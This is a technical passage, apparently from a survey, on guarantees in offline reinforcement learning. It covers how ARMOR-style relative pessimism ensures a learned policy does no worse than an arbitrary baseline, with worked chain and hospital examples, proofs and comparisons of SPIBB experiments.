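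One solution is to require that the log cover the baseline. ATAC's second theorem then already limits the shortfall, if β is well chosen. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend ATAC to problems with a safety cost and claim improvement on "an arbitrary reference policy". Their critic must have a small average error under a whole class of reweightings of the log. If one of these reweightings turns the logged distribution into the baseline's, the critic's average error is also small on the states the baseline visits. The resulting error shrinks as 1/√N, faster than ATAC's. But their theorem requires the ratio d^π_ref/d^μ to belong to the class of weights, which are bounded. In the example the ratio is infinite at Z, so the theorem does not apply to this baseline. They also prove it only for β = 2, and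 their guarantee over a range of β is for the behaviour policy.

Another idea is to go through μ twice:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = ( J(π) − J(μ) ) − ( J(π_ref) − J(μ) )

The lemma expresses each bracket as an average over logged states, so this identity is exact and needs no records from the baseline. However, it needs two value functions, Q^π and Q^π_ref. If the critic chooses them independently, it can judge the two policies in different environments, as in the separate test. It can then value starting the drug at 0 for the new policy and at 1 for the baseline, even when the two policies are the same, so the baseline appears worse than itself by 1. The bound is then no longer exact at π_ref, and the last step of the proof fails.

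The two value functions have to come from the same environment, and computing both from one model of it ensures that they do. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore replace ATAC's critic with a worst-case model, which the algorithm can also use to simulate the states the baseline would visit.

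## Guarantees against an arbitrary baseline through worst-case models

With a complete model M of the environment, an algorithm can compute the returns of both policies, J_M(π) and J_M(π_ref), under the same assumptions. It then chooses

π̂ = the policy π in Π that maximises min over M in 𝓜_α of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) ]

where 𝓜_α is the version space, the set of models that fit the log well enough. This is relative pessimism with a baseline of the user's choice. The solution is the policy that passes the joint test by the widest margin. The log affects the result only through the set of models, so it need not come from π_ref or contain any of its actions.

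### From finite problems to general model classes

Petrik and colleagues stated this objective in 2016 for problems with finitely many states and known rewards. They estimate transition probabilities from observed frequencies. The set then contains every environment whose probabilities for each state-action pair differ from the estimates, in total, by at most

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

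In the 25-state example used earlier, this margin is about 0.22 for a state-action pair with 1,000 records. For a pair with 12 records or fewer, the margin is wide enough to allow any distribution over next states. The set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ.

Counts help little when states rarely repeat, so ARMOR (Xie et al.; Bhardwaj et al.) starts from a class 𝓜 of candidate models, which can be neural networks. A model's misfit is the sum, over all logged transitions, of −log P_M(s′ | s, a) plus the squared reward error divided by V_max². The version space contains every model whose misfit is within α of the lowest.

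If the rewards are known, α = log(|𝓜|/δ) is large enough to keep the true model in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For any candidate M, consider the ratio of the probability M gives to the logged transitions to their probability under the true model. Averaged over possible logs, this ratio is 1, because M's own probabilities sum to 1 at every step. The ratio is also non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds |𝓜|/δ with probability at most δ/|𝓜|. Summing over the class, the probability that any model's log-likelihood exceeds the true model's by more than log(|𝓜|/δ) is at most δ. Unknown rewards only multiply the required α by a constant. The argument averages only over next states, so it holds whichever policy chose the actions.

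Suppose a drug cures a patient with unknown probability p, and the class contains 1,000 evenly spaced values of p between 0 and 1. With δ = 5%, α is log(20,000), or about 9.9. If 60 of 100 treated patients recovered, the version space contains the values from about 0.38 to 0.80. If 6,000 of 10,000 recovered, it contains the values from about 0.58 to 0.62. If the log contains no treated patients, all 1,000 values remain in the version space.

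### Why the learned policy is no worse

The proof needs the true environment to be in the version space and π_ref to be in Π. Then

J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ min over M of [ J_M(π̂) − J_M(π_ref) ]

= max over π of min over M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) ]

≥ min over M of [ J_M(π_ref) − J_M(π_ref) ] = 0

The first line holds because the true environment is one of the models, so the true gain is at least the smallest gain across the set. The second follows from the definition of π̂. The third holds because π_ref is one of the candidate policies, and its gain over itself is zero in every model.

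Unlike ATAC's proof, this one doesn't start from an average over logged states, which equals the learned policy's gain over μ but not over any other baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no error term for the finite log. Increasing α only adds models and can't exclude the true one, so the guarantee still holds.

The first line also gives a lower bound on the gain for the particular log. If the worst-case gain is 0.3, the new policy beats the baseline by at least 0.3.

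### A choice between a logged and an unlogged action

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the method with a chain of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The behaviour policy always goes left, and the baseline always goes right. The log therefore contains the reward at the left end but no information about the right.

We can reduce this to a single choice between left and right. Left gives a reward of 0.1. The baseline chooses right, which gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so the version space contains two models.

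| Learned policy | Gain over the baseline if right pays 0 | Gain over the baseline if right pays 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Left half the time | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going left could fall short of the baseline by 0.9, while going right carries no such risk, so the method keeps the baseline and gets a reward of 1. An absolutely pessimistic method would go left, which is certain to give a reward of 0.1.

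Nothing in the logged data favours the action right, so the method chooses it only because the user named it as the baseline. If the reward for right is 0, the method chooses it anyway and gets 0.1 less reward than the behaviour policy. The guarantee still holds, because the learned policy matches a baseline that is itself bad. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a hospital that is unsure whether its protocol is better than the logged practice to find out.

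The same reasoning applies over several steps, where it corrects the error of the modified ATAC objective in the earlier two-step example. In that example, the baseline and the new policy both started a drug and reached a state Z that was not in the log, where the new policy earned 0.7 less than the baseline. The version space contains a model in which the baseline's action in Z earns 1 and every other action earns 0. In the worst case, a policy that departs from the baseline in Z therefore does worse than the baseline, unless a guaranteed gain elsewhere makes up for the loss.

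### Whether earlier guarantees covered only the behaviour policy

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, robust improvement had been "limited to comparing against the data collection policy", and Xie and colleagues say much the same. As a statement about guarantees, this is wrong. Petrik and colleagues, whom neither paper cites, had already given the safety proof above in different notation, and it makes no reference to the policy that collected the data. In finite problems with known rewards and a deterministic baseline, their result is a strong guarantee. It is also robust because the counts and δ fix the margins e(s, a) in advance, and wider margins are also safe.

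It holds up better for practical algorithms. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Petrik and colleagues propose setting the margin e to zero for every action the baseline takes. The problem then reduces to finding the best worst-case return, which takes polynomial time. They justify this shortcut by arguing that the baseline often generates the data, so its transitions are well known, and that uncertain transitions often affect both policies similarly, so their effects largely cancel.

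The first reason is the assumption that π_ref = μ. The second is about the difference between two returns, and it fails if the new policy avoids the uncertain transition. In the chain example, the shortcut treats the estimate for going right as exact, although the log contains no record of that action. The result therefore depends on the software's arbitrary default for unlogged actions. If the default sends them to the end that pays 0, the algorithm estimates the baseline's return as 0, chooses left and loses 0.9. If the default gives each end an equal chance, the algorithm estimates the baseline's return as 0.5 and keeps the baseline.

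The shortcut did well in the earlier experiment on a 36-state grid representing customers of a website, where a random policy collected the data. But that log contained all of the baseline's actions, and the estimates for those actions improved as the log grew. ARMOR's advances over the 2016 work are that it doesn't treat the baseline's transitions as known and that it extends the guarantee from finite tables to general classes of models.

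### When the true environment is not in the set

In a finite problem, the set of models that Petrik and colleagues construct seldom excludes the true environment, because it allows an action with few records to lead to any state. It can still exclude the true environment if the recorded state leaves out something that affects the outcome. A restricted model class can use data on logged actions to predict the results of unlogged ones, which makes larger gains possible, but the predictions may be wrong. Suppose every model in the class assigns right a reward of 0. Left then looks better by 0.1 in all of them, so the method chooses left and loses 0.9. The mistake can't be detected from the log, because all of these models fit the log perfectly.

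Bhardwaj and colleagues reply that the guarantee degrades gradually. If the class contains a model close to the true one, the user can raise α enough to keep that model in the set, and the guarantee then weakens by the error in the model's predictions of the two returns. This is reassuring if the class is slightly wrong everywhere, but less so for a baseline outside the data, because the model must also predict the baseline's return well, including in states missing from the log. In the example, the closest model's prediction of the baseline's return is off by 1.

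Even a nearly correct model can be excluded from the set. Suppose a complication has a true probability of 0.1% and the best available model gives it a probability of 0. The two distributions are almost identical, but the complication has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 records, and a single case makes the model's misfit infinite. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore suggest measuring closeness by the difference in log-probabilities, or smoothing the models so that no outcome has a probability of zero.

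Choosing a large model class and a large α is a safe precaution, but it enlarges the set of models over which the worst case is taken. This can reduce the worst-case gain over the baseline but never increase it. With a large enough set, the method can do no better than return the baseline.

### When the baseline is hard to query or to represent

ARMOR has to run the baseline inside each model, including in states that never occurred in the log. A written protocol or an existing program can supply an action for any state. If the baseline is the behaviour of clinicians who follow no written rule, the user needs a fitted copy of that behaviour. As with SPIBB, the user can't fit this copy to the offline log unless the log records these clinicians' decisions. Separate records of their decisions would be enough, even without outcomes, but the guarantee would then be relative to the copy.

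The baseline must also belong to the policy class Π, but a neural network might only approximate it. If the closest policy in the class is π̃, the last line of the proof becomes the minimum of J_M(π̃) − J_M(π_ref), which can be negative. In the chain example, an approximation that goes left 5% of the time has a worst case of −0.045. The loss can grow with the number of steps. If the approximation departs from the protocol 5% of the time at each of ten steps, it departs at least once in 40% of cases. The data limit the loss from a departure in well-covered states, but elsewhere the worst model can make each departure as harmful as the model class permits.

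This premise is the easiest to satisfy by design, because the user can define each policy as a correction to the baseline's action, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do in their experiments. A correction of zero reproduces the baseline exactly, even where the log has no data.

### Solving the game

The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact solution. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They prove that the seemingly simpler problem of finding the worst model for one given policy is also NP-hard.

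In this setting, the worst-case return of a single policy is much easier to find than the worst-case difference between two policies' returns. For a single policy, an algorithm can work backwards from the last step and give each uncertain transition its least favourable probabilities. This method fails for the difference because both policies may use the same transition, and a model must assign it the same probabilities for both. The probabilities that are worst for the new policy may be just as bad for the baseline.

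*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2016 proof works only under a restriction on the policies, and gives a proof without it. The new proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "a or b or not c". Uncertain transitions represent each appearance of a variable, so choosing a model means choosing a value for every appearance. One policy's return depends on whether every condition holds, and the other's on whether all appearances of the same variable agree. With n variables, the largest possible difference in return is 2 if the problem has a solution and at most 2 − 1/n if it doesn't. A fast method for finding the worst model would therefore solve any satisfiability problem quickly.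 This holds even if the process never returns to a state and the uncertainty about each transition is independent of the rest.

The computation is easy if the two policies share no uncertain transition and the uncertainties are independent. An algorithm can then compute the worst case of one policy and the best case of the other separately, which is the separate test. The computation becomes hard when the policies share uncertain transitions, which is also when the joint test has an advantage over the separate test.

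Checking only the extreme models can miss cases where a policy does worse than the baseline. In one example, the discount factor is 0.5 and an action leads to a state c with unknown probability x, and otherwise to a state worth 2. After c, the first policy returns to the start and tries again, while the second earns nothing more. If the first policy is the baseline, the second falls short by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This shortfall is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but about 0.07 at x = 0.54, so checking only the two extremes would wrongly pass the second policy.

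An approximate solution can still be safe, depending on which part is approximated. The first line of the proof holds for every policy, so any policy with a worst-case gain of at least zero is safe, even if another policy's is larger. An algorithm can therefore stop its search over policies early and lose only some of the gain. It can also replace the worst-case gain with a lower bound that is easier to compute, such as the one from the separate test. But it must not miss the worst model. For example, if it considered only the model in which right gives a reward of 0, it would choose left. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the search over models does not find the worst one, and their neural-network version searches by gradient steps, which may not reach it.

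Better algorithms may be hard to find. Jiang and Xie consider a learner that has a subroutine for finding the worst model for any policy and improves its policy in small steps, as the theoretical version of ATAC does. For absolute pessimism, they prove that this works when all the models share the same transitions and differ only in their rewards, but they leave the general case open.

The best policy may also have to be random. Petrik and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions in an environment that has two possible forms:

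| Policy | Return in form 1 | Return in form 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the first action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action beats the baseline in only one of the two forms, but choosing between the two actions at random gains 0.5 in both. A method that considers only deterministic policies is still safe but can't guarantee any gain here, and Petrik and colleagues show that no constant factor bounds the loss from this restriction. A hospital might object to assigning treatments at random, but it could then miss out on a guaranteed improvement.

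### Competing with well-covered policies

ARMOR's second theorem, mentioned earlier, compares π̂ with any policy π_cp in the class. It uses a version of the concentrability coefficient that depends on the models:

C_𝓜(π) = max over M in 𝓜 of (average error of M under d^π) / (average error of M under d^μ)

The error at a state-action pair combines the squared errors in the next-state probabilities and in the reward. If α is a suitable constant times log(|𝓜|/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

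J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max/(1 − γ)) · ( √C_𝓜(π_cp) + √C_𝓜(π_ref) ) · √( log(|𝓜|/δ) / n )

for a log of n transitions. Suppose C_𝓜(π_cp) = 4. With a baseline whose coefficient is 1, the sum of the two roots is 3. With a baseline whose coefficient is 100, the sum is 12, and the same bound requires 16 times as much data.

The proof shows why the baseline's coverage matters. Let M be the model in which π_cp gains least over the baseline. Since π̂ has the best worst-case gain, its shortfall is at most

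[ J(π_cp) − J_M(π_cp) ] + [ J_M(π_ref) − J(π_ref) ]

The first bracket is how much M underestimates the comparison policy's value, and the second is how much it overestimates the baseline's. M fits the log, so each bracket is small if the log covers the policy in it. In the chain example, suppose that going right actually gives reward 0 and that π_cp goes left. The log covers π_cp perfectly, so the first bracket is zero. But a model in which going right gives reward 1 overestimates the baseline's value by 1, and more records of going left will never rule that model out. The actual shortfall is 0.1, and it doesn't shrink with more of these records either.

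Petrik and colleagues give a similar bound on how far their policy falls short of the optimal policy, with one term for the model's error along the optimal policy's path and another for its error along the baseline's. The bound is never larger than the baseline's own shortfall, because their policy is guaranteed to perform no worse than the baseline.

Any α above the threshold preserves the guarantee against the baseline, but the second theorem's bound grows roughly with √α, so setting α higher than necessary weakens the performance guarantee. Choosing π_ref = μ makes the baseline's coefficient 1, and ARMOR then competes with every well-covered policy, but the user loses the guarantee against any other baseline.

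The coefficient C_𝓜 is never larger than the standard one, and it can be finite when the standard one is infinite. On the icy grid described earlier, the chance of slipping was the same on every square. If every model in the class has this property, and nothing else is uncertain, a model's error is the same everywhere, so the coefficient is 1 even for a baseline that crosses squares missing from the log. An experiment by Petrik and colleagues on trading energy with a battery has a similar structure. The physics of the battery is known, and prices change in the same way whatever the trader does, so a record of prices is equally informative about every trading policy. In such problems, the difference between the baseline and the behaviour policy matters much less than in medicine, where the unknown is usually how patients respond to the treatment.

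Without such a structure, and with a baseline that the log doesn't cover, the two theorems together guarantee no loss, but they don't guarantee any particular gain. A gain is still possible. In an earlier two-step example, the new policy earned 0.3 more than the baseline in a well-recorded first step, and then both took the same unlogged action. Both coefficients may be infinite there, because both policies depend on that action. The second theorem then gives no useful bound, even though the worst-case gain is 0.3. Its proof bounds the two brackets separately, so the shared unknown reward can't cancel. For a particular log, the worst-case gain is more informative than the theorem's bound, if the user can compute it.

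### Extensions since 2024

*Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) applies the same argument to control engineering, where the unknown environment is a linear system and the baseline is an existing controller. The method minimises the largest shortfall from the baseline over a set of possible systems. In the paper's example, some of these systems need a stronger response than the baseline gives, and others need a weaker one. Ordinary worst-case design produces a controller that barely reacts. The new method keeps the baseline, because no change would improve on it in every system.

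*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) relaxes an assumption that is important in medicine, that the log records everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Its set contains every environment consistent with the data and with a limited amount of hidden influence. For a single decision between treating and not treating, with no restriction on the policy class, the data give a range for the effect of treatment on each kind of patient, and the best policy keeps the baseline's decision whenever that range includes zero. For example, the hospital keeps its protocol if treatment changes the chance of recovery by between −0.1 and +0.3, but treats if the range is 0.05 to 0.3. The result holds for any baseline, and it avoids the computational difficulty described above because the decision doesn't affect which later states the patient reaches.

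Other work reduces the uncertainty by collecting data after deployment. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) keeps the aim of matching the policy that produced the log, so its baseline is again μ. Engelen, Junges and colleagues prepare several policies offline, each suited to a different part of the set of models, and choose among them as new observations arrive. In a simulated data centre, the largest shortfall from the best policy for the true conditions fell from 14.3 with one prepared policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. These figures assume that the system already knows which of its policies is best. To find out, it has to try them in the real environment, where some may perform worse than the baseline.

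## How the choice of baseline changes the best policy

If we knew the environment, the same policy would have the highest return, the largest gain over a baseline and the smallest regret, which is the shortfall in return from the best possible policy in that environment. The returns of the baseline and the best policy would be fixed, so measuring every policy against either one would not change their ranking. With a version space, these returns differ from model to model. This can change which model is worst for a policy, and therefore which policy has the best worst case.

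In online learning, new data eventually rule out the wrong models, so the three goals coincide in the long run. Xie and colleagues point out that in offline learning, two models that the log doesn't distinguish both stay in the version space.

### The chain under three goals

The chain from the previous section reduces to one choice between going left, which gives a reward of 0.1, and going right, which never appears in the log and gives a reward of either 0 or 1. A policy that goes right with probability q has a return of 0.1(1 − q) if the reward for going right is 0, and 0.1 + 0.9q if it is 1.

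Absolute pessimism looks at the lower of these returns, 0.1(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0. It always goes left.

The policy that relative pessimism chooses depends on the baseline. If the baseline goes right, the method also goes right, as the previous section showed. If the baseline goes left, the gain is either −0.1q or 0.9q. The worst-case gain, −0.1q, is highest at q = 0, so the method also goes left.

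The third goal is to minimise the largest regret over the version space:

max over M of [ J_M(π*_M) − J_M(π) ]

where π*_M is the best policy in model M. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls the policy that achieves this minimax optimal. If right pays 0, the best policy goes left and the regret is 0.1q. If right pays 1, the best policy goes right and the regret is 0.9(1 − q). The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 0.9, with a regret of 0.09.

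| Goal | Probability of going right | Return if right pays 0 | Return if right pays 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pessimism | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Relative pessimism, baseline goes left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Relative pessimism, baseline goes right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

When the baseline goes left, absolute and relative pessimism lead to the same policy, because left earns 0.1 in both models and relative pessimism therefore subtracts 0.1 from a policy's return in each.

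### Two baselines that conflict

Suppose the user wants a policy that is no worse than either the logged behaviour, which goes left, or the unlogged baseline, which goes right. A policy that goes right with probability q could fall short of the logged behaviour by up to 0.1q and of the baseline by up to 0.9(1 − q). The first shortfall is zero only at q = 0 and the second only at q = 1, so no policy can guarantee both requirements. ARMOR's guarantee holds for any baseline, but only for one at a time. Always going right matches the baseline but could lose 0.1 relative to the logged behaviour, while always going left could lose 0.9 relative to the baseline.

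The smallest shortfall a policy can guarantee against both baselines is 0.09, again at q = 0.9. A user who cares more about one baseline can choose a different compromise. Accepting another 0.01 of possible loss against left reduces the possible loss against right by 0.09.

The hospital whose log contains only waiting has the same problem. Suppose waiting earns a known reward ℓ and starting the drug earns an unknown amount between 0 and 1. The best compromise starts the drug with probability 1 − ℓ, which keeps the average reward within ℓ(1 − ℓ) of the better of always waiting and always starting. With ℓ = 0.4, the hospital would start the drug in 60% of cases and fall at most 0.24 short. Without randomising, the best it could guarantee is a shortfall of at most 0.4, by always starting. Jiang and Xie give a similar example in which two actions have equal worst-case regret and choosing between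 them at random halves it. These limits apply to the average across patients. If the drug turned out to be useless, the 60% of patients who got it would bear the whole loss.

In the chain, the compromise between the two baselines is also the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, because in each model one of the baselines is the best policy. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose the chain had another unlogged action whose reward is also either 0 or 1, independently of the reward for right. The compromise between left and right would still have a shortfall of at most 0.09. But the policy with the smallest worst-case regret would choose each of the two unlogged actions with probability 0.5 and never go left, and its regret could be as high as 0.5. Minimising regret protects against missing out on any action that might be good, including actions that nobody has ever used. A hospital with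 several untested drugs is unlikely to want that protection, which is a reason to compare with named baselines instead.

### The fixed-point lemma

In the chain, relative pessimism returned whichever baseline it was given. Xie and colleagues call a policy a fixed point if relative pessimism can return it when it is the baseline. This happens exactly when no policy in the class Π has a positive worst-case gain over it. Their lemma identifies these fixed points.

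Let 𝓜 be any subset of the version space 𝓜_α, and let ψ be any rule that assigns a number to each model in 𝓜. If π maximises, over the policies in Π,

min over M in 𝓜 of [ J_M(π) + ψ(M) ]

then π is a fixed point.

To prove it, suppose that some other policy π̄ in Π beat π by at least g > 0 in every model of the version space. Every model in 𝓜 is also in the version space, so for each of them

J_M(π̄) + ψ(M) ≥ J_M(π) + ψ(M) + g

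The minimum over 𝓜 would then be at least g higher for π̄ than for π, which contradicts the assumption that π has the highest minimum.

The converse also holds. If π is a fixed point, take the whole version space as 𝓜 and set ψ(M) = −J_M(π). Then no policy has a minimum over 𝓜 above zero, and π achieves zero, so π is optimal. The fixed points are therefore exactly the policies that are optimal for some worst-case criterion of this form.

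Different choices of 𝓜 and ψ give familiar policies:

| Policy | Models in 𝓜 | ψ(M) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pessimism | All | 0 |
| Relative pessimism with any baseline | All | −J_M(π_ref) |
| Smallest worst-case regret | All | −J_M(π*_M) |
| Best policy in one particular model | That model only | 0 |

The last row covers some reckless policies, such as the optimistic policy, which is optimal in whichever model consistent with the data allows the highest return. Relative pessimism can't guarantee an improvement on this policy, because that model may be the true one, and no other policy does better in it.

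In the chain, every policy is a fixed point, so a baseline that chooses between left and right with equal probability is returned unchanged. Raising q, the probability of choosing right, helps if right gives a reward of 1 and hurts if it gives 0. Lowering q does the opposite, so no change is an improvement in both models.

"Unimprovable" here means only that no policy has a positive worst-case gain over the baseline. Suppose the chain had an extra action that pays 0.1 if right pays 0, and 0.5 if right pays 1. This action is never worse than left and sometimes better, but its worst-case gain over left is zero, so left is still a fixed point and ARMOR may return either. A tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the higher average gain over the models, would select the better action at no risk.

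### Why repeated runs give no further gain

Using ARMOR's output as the baseline for another run gives no further guaranteed improvement. The output of the first run is optimal for the criterion with ψ(M) = −J_M(π_ref), so by the second row of the table it is a fixed point. This can also be shown directly. Suppose another policy beat the output by g in every model. Then its worst-case gain over the original baseline would also be larger by at least g, and the first run would have chosen it.

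For example, suppose the agent can also stay in the middle of the chain, which is known to give zero reward, and the baseline stays half the time and goes right half the time. ARMOR replaces staying with going left and still goes right half the time. This raises the expected return by 0.05 in both models. A second run changes nothing, because any further change would be a gamble on the reward for going right.

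The lemma also covers combinations of methods. Running ARMOR on the output of an absolutely pessimistic algorithm cannot guarantee a gain if both use the same version space and policy class and solve their problems exactly. Relaxing any of these conditions can allow further improvement. A neural-network version may not reach the best policy, so a second run might help. Choi and colleagues trained a series of four policies that did gain from repetition, but they used TD3+BC, which the lemma does not cover because it does not maximise a worst case over a version space. A larger policy class can also help, for example by adding randomised policies where a method had considered only deterministic ones. New data can help by removing models from the version space. In the chain example, one record of going right would reveal the reward for doing so, and at most one of the two pure policies would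 still be a fixed point.

### The baseline as a statement of the goal

Xie and colleagues conclude that the baseline is "more than a hyperparameter" because it defines the algorithm's objective. A hyperparameter such as the size of the version space has a value that suits the data, even if the user doesn't know it. But the user can't determine from the chain's log whether to choose left or right as the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly argue that maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret can't be ranked in general, since each is optimal by definition for its own goal.

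Both papers also describe these two goals as special cases of relative pessimism. For regret, this is true only in a trivial sense: a user who already knew the policy with the smallest worst-case regret could name it as the baseline, and the method could return it. But no fixed baseline turns the objective into regret. In the chain, such a baseline would have to earn 0.1 in the model where going right gives a reward of 0, and 1 in the model where going right gives 1, so it would have to go left in the first and right in the second. For this reason, Jiang and Xie, who also co-wrote the earlier papers, state in 2025 that regret is not a special case.

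### Whether pessimism is better at all

The usual view is that an offline learner should be pessimistic. Steier, for example, calls optimism "counterproductive" in this setting. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenged this view for one-step problems in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They studied rules that score each action i by its average reward plus α/√n_i, where n_i is its number of records, and choose the action with the highest score. A rule is pessimistic if α is negative and optimistic if α is positive. With α = 0, it uses only the averages.

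They proved that no method can guarantee an expected regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records of the least-logged action. They also proved that every α in a range around zero achieves this rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Pessimism therefore has no advantage over optimism in the rate of worst-case regret. In the worst problems for all these rules, regret depends on the least-logged action, which may be the best or the worst one, and the log contains little evidence of which.

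The result is less informative about missing actions than it seems. With two actions, the upper bound guarantees nothing unless each action has more than 200 records, because otherwise it is at least 1, the largest possible regret. The bound also ignores constant factors, which can be large. In the chain, the optimistic choice has a worst-case regret of 0.1, and the pessimistic choice has one of 0.9.

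The rules perform very differently on individual problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records, and optimism does well if the bad actions do, because it then avoids them. Xiao and colleagues compared their regret bounds on problems where a random set of m out of k actions has very many records and the others have one each. The bound for pessimism is better with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This lower limit is 50% for two actions and 99.6% for ten actions of which five are well logged. In their simulations, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the two-action problems, and pessimism did better on nearly all problems with many actions.

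This comparison depends on the logged actions having been chosen at random. Clinicians tend to choose treatments they believe in, so their logs favour pessimism even more. If the log comes from a different task, most of its actions may be bad for the present one, and optimism or a good unlogged baseline can then do better.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which some other reasonable rule has many times less regret, and the ratio grows without limit as the log grows. But the ratio can be large even when both regrets are too small to notice. In their proof, with 100 records of each action, the true average rewards are 1 and 0, and the rule that picks the action with the higher observed average is wrong in fewer than one in a trillion logs. A biased rule may err even less often.

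They defend pessimism by a different standard, which divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Of the three rules, only pessimism is nearly optimal by this standard. To meet it, however, a rule needs low regret only where the log covers the best action well, so the result is no reason to prefer pessimism when the best action is missing from the log.

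Xiao and colleagues tested rules that are pessimistic about return by measuring their regret, the shortfall from the optimal policy. Xie and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the rules were not designed for that measure. The chain supports this objection to the extent that neither always going left nor always going right minimises worst-case regret. But the finding is still relevant. Researchers who recommend pessimism often evaluate it by regret, so it is fair to ask whether pessimism does better by that measure.

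Later work mostly reconciles the two sides by specifying which problems or comparison the guarantee covers. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, which shares an author with the 2021 paper, explains that Rashidinejad and colleagues found an advantage for pessimism because they fixed how well the log covers the best action, whereas Xiao and colleagues did not. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes pessimism as minimax optimal, but reports that a method without pessimism also achieves the best possible rate when the log covers every state and action.

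*Balancing optimism and pessimism* also measures regret against the policy that produced the log, and this measure does distinguish the rules. If every action but one has many records, an optimistic rule picks the remaining one and may do much worse than the logged policy. But in the chain, against a baseline that goes right, the optimistic rule loses nothing because it also goes right, while the pessimistic rule may lose 0.9. The argument that pessimism protects against loss therefore applies to π_ref = μ and doesn't carry over to a baseline outside the data.

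A policy that can learn after deployment can try an action missing from the data and keep it if it seems better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests this on a problem with two actions and 100 decisions. The logged action gives a reward half the time, and the other never appears in the log. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a learner always takes the logged action. A Bayesian learner, which maximises the average return over plausible models, briefly tries the other action and then settles on the one that seems better. It did slightly worse than the penalised learner when the unlogged action was bad and much better when it was good. In the chain, an agent with 100 attempts could go right once and then choose the better direction. Its shortfall from either baseline would be at most 0.001 per attempt, compared with 0.09 for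 the best fixed policy. But the trial can harm the people it affects, who in medicine could be patients.

### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is used to define the goal, it should be the policy whose performance the new one has to match, usually the one that would otherwise stay in use. The size of the guaranteed gain is a poor criterion for choosing a baseline, because bad baselines are easy to beat. In the chain where the agent can stay in the middle, ARMOR goes left when the baseline always stays, for a guaranteed gain of 0.1. If the baseline goes right, there is no guaranteed gain, although going right may be ten times as good as going left.

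If two baselines matter, the user can choose the policy that maximises the smaller of the two worst-case gains, though that gain may be negative. Running the method separately with each baseline would not reveal that the baselines conflict, because each run would show no loss against its own baseline.

Outside evidence about the baseline can help more than changing the objective. Suppose the hospital's records show that its protocol of always starting the drug earns between 0.65 and 0.75 on patients similar to those in the log. This rules out every model in which starting earns less than 0.65. Since waiting earns 0.4, absolute pessimism, relative pessimism with either baseline, and regret all select starting. Weaker evidence also helps. If the records showed only that starting earns between 0.3 and 0.75, the best compromise would start the drug in about 78% of cases, and its largest possible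 shortfall from the better policy would drop from 0.24 to about 0.08.

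## Experiments with a baseline that did not collect the data

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR, on logs from policies other than the baseline. The SPIBB experiment tests whether the method still works in this case, which its proof doesn't cover. ARMOR's proof covers the case but assumes an exact solution, which neural networks only approximate, so the ARMOR experiment tests whether the approximation is good enough.

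### SPIBB on logs from a random policy

In SPIBB's 5 × 5 gridworld, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a return of 0.6, which corresponds to arriving in roughly 10 steps. The baseline has a return of 0.4, which corresponds to about 18 steps.

In 2019, Laroche and colleagues ran the experiment first with logs from the baseline and then with logs from a policy that picks each direction with equal probability. SPIBB copied the same baseline in both cases. The mean of the worst 1% of the 100,000 runs is an average over 1,000 policies.

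The experiments compared SPIBB with ordinary optimisation in the fitted model, with Thomas and colleagues' high-confidence policy improvement, and with a method from Petrik and colleagues that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely logged actions.

| Method | Logs from the baseline | Logs from a random policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Safe, except slightly below the baseline with a low threshold and 10 trajectories | Not fully safe with N∧ of 10 or less and 20 trajectories or fewer |
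| Relaxed SPIBB | Better than the original | Slightly worse than the original |
| Ordinary optimisation | Some very poor policies, even from large logs | Safe from 100 trajectories |
| Penalty for rare actions | Good on average, some very poor policies from small logs | No better than ordinary optimisation |
| High-confidence improvement | Nearly safe | Finds it harder to improve on the baseline |

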